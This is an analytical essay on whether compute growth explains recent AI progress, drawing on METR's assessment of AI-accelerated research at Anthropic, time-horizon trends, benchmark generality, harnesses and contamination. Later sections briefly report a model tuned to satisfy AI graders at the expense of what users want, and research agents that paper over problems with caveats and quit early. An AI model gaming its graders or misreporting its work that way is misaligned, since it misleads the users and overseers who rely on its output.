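The dates are probably outdated, since the model starts from a doubling time of seven months and progress has been faster since 2024. The faster pace is also a problem for the theory, which requires compute and the time horizon to grow in proportion. A lasting acceleration in capability should therefore come with a similar acceleration in compute. If it doesn't, something other than compute has to explain it.

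Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiment compute is the only limit on research. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but the calculation depends on estimates of how well researchers and chips can substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe as inconclusive an attempt to measure this substitution from changes in relative prices. Laboratories have expanded their staff and compute together, so it is also hard to separate how much each has contributed to better algorithms.

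AI systems could weaken the link between compute and capability by doing more of the research themselves. The model from Whitfill and colleagues rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such an acceleration would require each additional unit of model capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, though they think the figure has been rising. By these estimates, progress still depends on growth in outside inputs such as compute and staff, but the gap between 9% and 15% is too small and uncertain to rely on for long-range forecasts.

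Some historical evidence suggests that new ideas need less compute than laboratories use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original research took. For those that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year. Yet researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which can require much more compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

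The transformer took little compute to develop, but its benefits grow with compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on a single machine with eight chips. Gundlach's extrapolation puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023. If future innovations follow the same pattern, a slowdown in compute would also make laboratories' gains from existing ideas grow more slowly, even if researchers kept finding new ideas at the same rate.

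## The speed-up in progress and METR's inspection of Anthropic

Statistical studies struggle to separate compute from better methods because both have grown steadily. A change of pace gives analysts more to work with. If the gains from the two simply add up, then

yearly gain = a × g + b

Here g is the yearly growth of training compute in orders of magnitude, while a and b are, as before, the gains from a tenfold increase in compute and from a year of better methods. If the yearly gain rises while g stays the same, then either b has risen or developers have raised a by getting more out of each unit of compute. Faster growth in training compute can't explain the rise. Compute growth could still account for much of the gain before the change, because the test only concerns the difference between the two periods.

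### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the ECI rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Compute for the largest training runs kept growing at the same rate, about fivefold a year, and growth in AI chip sales slowed. Epoch AI suggests that the speed-up came from reasoning models and the laboratories' growing use of RL, which arrived at roughly the same time.

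The 90% figure depends partly on slow progress in the year before the break. The top ECI score rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 27 points in the next 19 months, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The acceleration looks smaller if the slow period is treated as a temporary pause after GPT-4 rather than as the normal pace.

A more careful follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve only to early data, used it to predict scores up to six months ahead, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

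On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data aren't enough to determine a growth rate. The team also checked whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster, and got similar results when it filled in the days between releases.

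WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not focused on in RL. But the test had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and RL works best.

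The 2024 speed-up is therefore good evidence that the run-size version of the timeline claim does not fully explain progress. It is weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general. RL compute was growing much faster than total training compute because it had started from so little, and models were also using more inference compute on each answer. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes because they all happened within a few months.

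### METR's time horizon since 2025

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's first task update of 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly.

That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, still a tenfold increase a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply a slightly slower pace, a doubling every 4.2 months, but the tasks changed in between. Comparisons across task sets can be very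 misleading. METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in April, and comparing that with the 27 hours would wrongly suggest that progress had nearly stopped.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR estimates how long each task takes a person by averaging the successful human attempts, then treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with realistic errors in those times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would leave the growth rate unchanged because it multiplies early and late horizons by the same amount. The doubling time would change, however, if METR gave its harder tasks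 to more skilled people, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

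Figures from inside OpenAI suggest much shorter horizons for everyday research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The time horizon at 50% success would thus be around three hours in October, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Progress was still fast, since agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. Ramez Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% reliability OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

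### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public trends show when models improved, but outsiders have to guess how much compute was used. METR had a rare chance to see both. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute in many areas, and historical data on the efficiency of its pretraining and RL. The list thezvi quotes also includes staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from these records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information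 too sensitive to share.

In METR's main public measurement, which uses AECI, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The estimate includes three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that ended between July and October. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which reduces the distortion from release schedules. An earlier estimate by Anthropic, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7.

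Weighing all its evidence, including some it couldn't publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the team shared this view.

METR was much firmer about compute. thezvi quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, although Anthropic was using more training compute than a year earlier. This finding matters more to the timeline debate than the exact size of the speed-up, because METR had seen Anthropic's own compute figures.

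Outsiders can't see those figures, but a rough calculation supports the same conclusion. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 before the change. Within Meta's model families, each tenfold increase in compute added about 9 points on the public ECI. If AECI behaves similarly, an extra 14 points a year would require compute's annual growth factor to be about 36 times what it was before. That is very hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

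METR's staff had expected a smaller speed-up. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the assessment, they reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

### Doubts about the twofold figure

The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval implies because, according to Brinsa, the interval covers only the error in each model's score. When METR also varied its assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and most versions fit the data about equally well. The range is this wide because AECI has no natural unit. The acceleration is larger if the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty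 than the main analysis assumes, since recent models have then improved more, and smaller if the tasks are closer together.

Mythos Preview causes another problem. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would bring a one-time jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) After allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. A similar refit by dprkay includes a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. He finds that a jump alone doesn't fit the scores of the newer internal models.

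| Treatment of the AECI scores | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Different assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 |
| One-time jump at Mythos, Ord | 1.4 |
| One-time jump at Mythos, dprkay | 1.63 |

If Ord is right, more than half of the apparent speed-up in the scores came from a single large run, which would mean that training compute still played an important role. This is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence that compute was not the cause, unless Anthropic's compute grew unusually slowly before or after Mythos, so that its average growth stayed the same. METR had the data to check this, while Ord had only the published scores. According to Rodriguez, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also points out that these scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic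 allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR could only state where a redaction affected its conclusions. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers with full access might have disagreed with METR. Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its work, which makes its judgment more credible, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

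The comparison with other companies is a more serious challenge to METR's explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. It also lists Anthropic's unusually low starting rate from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. nostalgebraist attributes the change to Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale RL and adds that the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. If the accelerations of 2024 and 2025 had compounded, the leading edge would be improving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were still too weak, so a similar speed-up at Anthropic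 a year later need not have come from them either.

That objection somewhat weakens the claim that AI caused the acceleration, but it doesn't support training compute as the cause, because nostalgebraist also attributes the faster progress to a change of method. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether the comparison with rivals undermined METR's result. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

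AECI also mainly covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and METR could not tell whether Anthropic's progress on messier work had doubled as well. But the index can also understate a speed-up. Scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, according to METR, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

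### AI-assisted research as a cause

METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began, and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, or 40% of all current progress. The rest comes from whatever produced the old pace, plus a little from other changes.

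Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Some of the remaining evidence is that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

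In informal Slack polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR reasonably treated this as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. Overall progress may also speed up by less than 12 times, because employees who work that much faster on some tasks still have to wait for training runs to finish.

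Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress could nevertheless both be true. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.) If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra estimates that they would have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

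Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour, L, and experiment compute, E, matter equally:

rate of new methods ∝ √(L × E)

With E growing no faster than before, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra calculates that a gain of about tenfold is needed, close to the staff's own estimate. The agreement is suggestive, but the formula is a simple assumption, and a different balance between labour and compute would change the answer a great deal.

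Most of the speed-up so far comes from AI helping people rather than working alone. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figure that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

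Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, excluding acceleration from growth in compute. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The errors are too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, but Anthropic's own data already suggested acceleration near the threshold before METR finished its work.

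### The part that compute still plays

METR's finding does not explain the earlier pace of progress, and steady growth in compute could account for much of it. The table extends Cotra's reasoning to different starting assumptions. This assumes that the overall pace doubled while training compute kept growing at the same rate.

| Training compute's share of the old pace | Its share of the new pace | Required speed-up in better methods |
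|---|---|---|
| One third | 17% | 2.5 times |
| One half | 25% | 3 times |
| Two thirds | 33% | 4 times |

Statistical studies of compute and algorithms are compatible with any of these rows. In each row, larger training runs add as many points a year as before, but those points are a smaller share of the total. A forecaster who extrapolates only from the size of training runs would now miss most of Anthropic's progress.

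Research agents also run on chips. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October at public prices, up 62% in a month, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At that rate, the median researcher would use about $600,000 worth in a 250-day working year, though OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower. A laboratory can now use inference compute to get something close to research labour, which it previously had to hire people for.

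METR's conclusion rules out faster growth in training compute, but inference compute for agents could have grown much faster than before and contributed to the speed-up. This makes the timeline claim harder to dismiss if it refers to total compute rather than the size of training runs. Better models would still be essential, since no amount of inference compute would have provided the same help two years ago. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff.

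METR found no sign that shortages of training compute, experiment compute, data or new ideas would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. If compute for experiments and agents did become scarce, Cotra's formula implies that the search for better methods would slow too, even with AI doing much more of the work.

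## Whether benchmark and product gains measure general intelligence

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks, as does nearly all the evidence linking compute to capability. But the timeline argument is about general intelligence, so it holds only if higher scores mean that models are getting better at human cognitive work as a whole, including the large part that nobody knows how to grade automatically.

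### What a single index captures

The ECI can combine dozens of benchmarks into one number because models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people, who tend to do well on many kinds of intelligence tests if they do well on one, and named the common factor g, for general intelligence. Because of this similarity, the ECI could be read as a measure of g for machines.

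Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* objects that g reflects only problems that can be put in a test, which have clear boundaries and verifiable answers. The essay also claims that skill at these problems has nothing to do with skill at vague ones, such as how to live a good life. It doesn't establish that, but it is right that tests sample only some kinds of problems, so correlations among the benchmarks in an index can't show how models do on work that no benchmark covers.

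Testing only a narrow sample of tasks is less of a problem with people than with AI systems. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote that in the human brain, many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. He coined the term "jagged intelligence" for AI systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* gives an example. In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's systems solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad. A few months later, several leading chatbots advised a software engineer to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, even though he had told them he needed to take his car there.

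When skills are this uneven, an average depends heavily on which tasks the testers chose. RoboDojo, an academic robotics benchmark, has 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on it, ahead of specialised robot models, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. GPT-6 Astra was excellent at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but poor at precise movements. A couple more precision tasks could have given another model the highest average.

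General capability benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks with clear answers. METR rated the tasks it used to measure time horizons for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Tasks in the two harder sets averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas METR rated writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that few if any of the tasks involved working with other people, and that AI may improve at different rates on different kinds of work.

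RL makes this bias worse. Tasks that a computer can score easily suit both benchmarks and RL training, which needs an automatic reward. Laboratories therefore train hardest on the kind of task that the indices contain. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on checkable tasks and 2 on open-ended ones. An index with 90% checkable tasks would rise by 9.2 points a year, but performance in a job that was half open-ended would rise by only 6. The index would measure its own tasks accurately but still mislead someone using it to forecast AGI.

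### How broad the gains were in 2026

Still, a lot of intellectual work can be checked, and models now do well across much of it. AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. Some of the people who prompted such agents had no formal mathematical training.

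In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations across theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day, but specialists in neighbouring areas would need much longer, and the team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for under $3 each on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, scored 54%, so the problems were not easy for every model.

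No human physicist has this breadth, but all the problems come from one stage of research. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Before reaching such a calculation, physicists have to construct a theory, choose a worthwhile question about it, and turn that question into something they can calculate. Agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that research requires more than solving problems.

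Scores also fall when graders look at more than the final answer. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 43 problems that changed the assumptions behind known results, and graded the answers against detailed rubrics. Without access to outside material, the best model fully solved 74% of the problems and the worst 19%. Tools helped four of the models solve more, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. The grading and differences between the models tested may each explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks.

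Forecasting is a useful addition because it covers politics, economics and other subjects far from programming. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Forecasting requires a good deal of judgment, but forecasts can still be checked against what eventually happens.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes closer to measuring how a system learns something new. It comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. About 500 members of the public played the games beforehand, which gave ARC Prize a median number of actions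 for each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

That result makes a well-known criticism out of date. In 2025, Second Thoughts noted that models could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a person could often solve in minutes. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* used similar puzzles to question whether language models could learn a truly new idea from a few examples. Lists of things AI can't do become outdated quickly. But ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

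Language models have even made progress at controlling robots. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, which covered ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every model earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Astra's 61% success rate therefore combines results from tasks it has mastered and tasks it cannot do at all.

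The separate controller also matters, since Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Speed is another limit. A Yale doctoral student said in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra was "not very useful" for robotics yet, since it pauses for seconds to think about each movement. Still, a language model's ability to control a robot at all, without having been built for it, is evidence of generality.

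### Judgment and open-ended research

Models do worst on tasks where even experts struggle to say what a good answer is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, then kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had a confident preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

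With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time. Even the best result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the below-chance score may be bad luck. The results show no sign of improvement between Fable 5, released in June, and the newer models tested in November. However, the test measures agreement with experts, whose favourite proposals might not have led to the best research.

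Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, helped run a more realistic test. Their team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. Those researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an automated review found a problem, they added caveats to their findings instead of looking for a better approach. They stopped with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

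Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. But people inside AI labs report similar weaknesses. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of scientists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating a minor variation on existing work as a novel idea.

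Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they object to forecasts that use success on verifiable research tasks to measure how close that automation is.

The best evidence on the other side is a benchmark that scores research judgment by its results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had each model design experiments for eight AI research problems while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out, to separate the choice of experiment from programming skill. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same agent, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached equivalent results with 2.3 times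 less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

So models do have some research judgment, but these problems were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, and the researchers had already chosen them, so the models didn't have to decide what was worth studying. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined a task similar to that harder one. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The proposals matched each field's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

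TasteVal also shows how much the choice of measure can affect the apparent rate of progress. Frontier models' performance had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, when measured by how much compute a model saved relative to an expert. In the same experiments, performance measured by the quality of the final result had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A forecaster who saw only the compute trend would conclude that research judgment had started improving much faster.

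AGI forecasts depend heavily on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to open-ended ones. Second Thoughts asked in 2025 whether a model that developed judgment in mathematics or coding would have an advantage in messier subjects. The evidence since then is mixed. Models have become more useful to researchers in many fields, which suggests that some skills carry over, but they have improved much less at choosing problems and recognising a poor approach than at solving problems. The gap could close quickly if laboratories found a way to reward good judgment in training. AI research itself may also be checkable enough for models to accelerate it without much judgment about open-ended questions. In that case, weak results on TASTE would be a poor reason to expect AGI to take longer.

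### Marcus: tools and software did the work

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, doubts that scaled-up models are responsible for the recent gains. In early 2025, he argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that investors had spent around half a trillion dollars on the premise that scaling would lead to AGI, and that pure scaling had failed to do so. He has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in ordinary computer programs.

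Marcus now thinks the industry has adopted his approach. In an interview described in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 companies have wrapped their models in conventional software while giving the public the impression that they are just making the models bigger. He thinks they won't admit it because of pride and because a simple story attracts more investment.

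Developers call this software a harness. It decides what information reaches the model, carries out the commands the model requests, and manages its memory. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which runs to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at universities in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. That percentage describes how the harness is built, so it can't show how much of the product's ability comes from the harness and how much from the model.

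ARC-AGI-3 gives a more direct measurement, because ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

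Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort, with no change to the model or its training compute. Laurente-Ticong describes a similar effect in a physical robotics experiment by Robocurve. With better control software, Astra stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. In cases like these, Marcus is right that a product can improve a great deal while the model stays the same.

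But these experiments hold the model fixed, so they can't show how much models have improved. Measuring that requires changing the model while keeping the harness fixed. In Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, all nine models controlled the same simulated robot. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1 out of 100, including partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 71.0. In TasteVal, most models used the same simple software, and newer ones still did much better. OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o in 2025 with nearly the same pretraining, and much of that gain came from RL. Nobody has published a full comparison of old and new models in old and new harnesses, which would show how much each contributes and how much depends on the combination.

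The harness also supplies little of the knowledge that a task requires. As Infobae explains, the expert systems of the 1980s contained a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. In a modern agent, that knowledge comes from the model, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's harness for ARC-AGI-3 preserved Astra's reasoning so that it could reuse earlier work, but Astra had to discover the rules of each game itself.

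To keep track of the games, Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance and found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was using symbolic models of the world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature in an interview republished by Scientific American that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake. He is known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods using a lot of computation eventually beat human-designed ones. Astra's notation fits both views to some extent, because the symbols were evidently useful, as Marcus predicted, but a trained neural network produced them, not a programmer.

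Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* answered Marcus's earlier doubts that larger GPT-style models would ever reason well by pointing out that each larger model reasoned noticeably better than the last, and that reply has held up. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* similarly finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Neither article answers Marcus's newer argument about the source of recent gains. That argument is partly right, and it weakens the run-size version of the timeline claim in the same way that RL and long reasoning do. His stronger conclusion, that the models themselves account for little of the progress, doesn't fit the tests that kept the surrounding software the same. The evidence better supports his guess that Astra would do best in verifiable domains.

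### Contamination and tuning to tests

A benchmark score can also rise through contamination, in which a model has already seen the answers and scores higher without being any better. Scores also rise when a developer trains a model on tasks very similar to the benchmark. This usually does improve the model, but only on a narrow range of work, so a forecaster who takes the score as a sign of general ability will overestimate the gain.

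Contamination can't explain the solutions to open mathematical problems, because there was no answer to memorise. It probably doesn't explain the physics results either. When Chandra and colleagues removed web access, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 98% to 92%. They infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, but that would give a model only the methods, because the answers were unpublished. The team could not rule out that answers had leaked through AI tools, which some of the experts had used while solving their own problems.

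Public benchmarks with fixed questions are more vulnerable. OpenAI no longer evaluates its models on SWE-bench Verified because it thinks the benchmark has stopped measuring frontier coding ability. This is the set of software repairs on which it compared GPT-4.5 with o3-mini. *TasteVal*'s tasks and ARC Prize's "semi-private" games are kept from general release to avoid the same problem.

Faulty tests can also make models look worse. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded models' answers found broken evaluations, and that leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation. If scores on a benchmark stopped at 85% because the answer key was wrong for the remaining questions, AI progress would appear to have plateaued.

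Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes scores on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check, such as one that tests long professional projects. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it quoted the 99.9% result from its own harness and presented the model as AGI. ARC Prize's Mike Knoop said the evidence did not support that conclusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication, including lowering the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78%.

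Even a model's manner can reflect how developers grade it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but is poor at working out what the user wanted. If he is right, heavy use of automatic grading has made the model better at the work that graders notice and left it worse at the rest.

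### Usage and revenue

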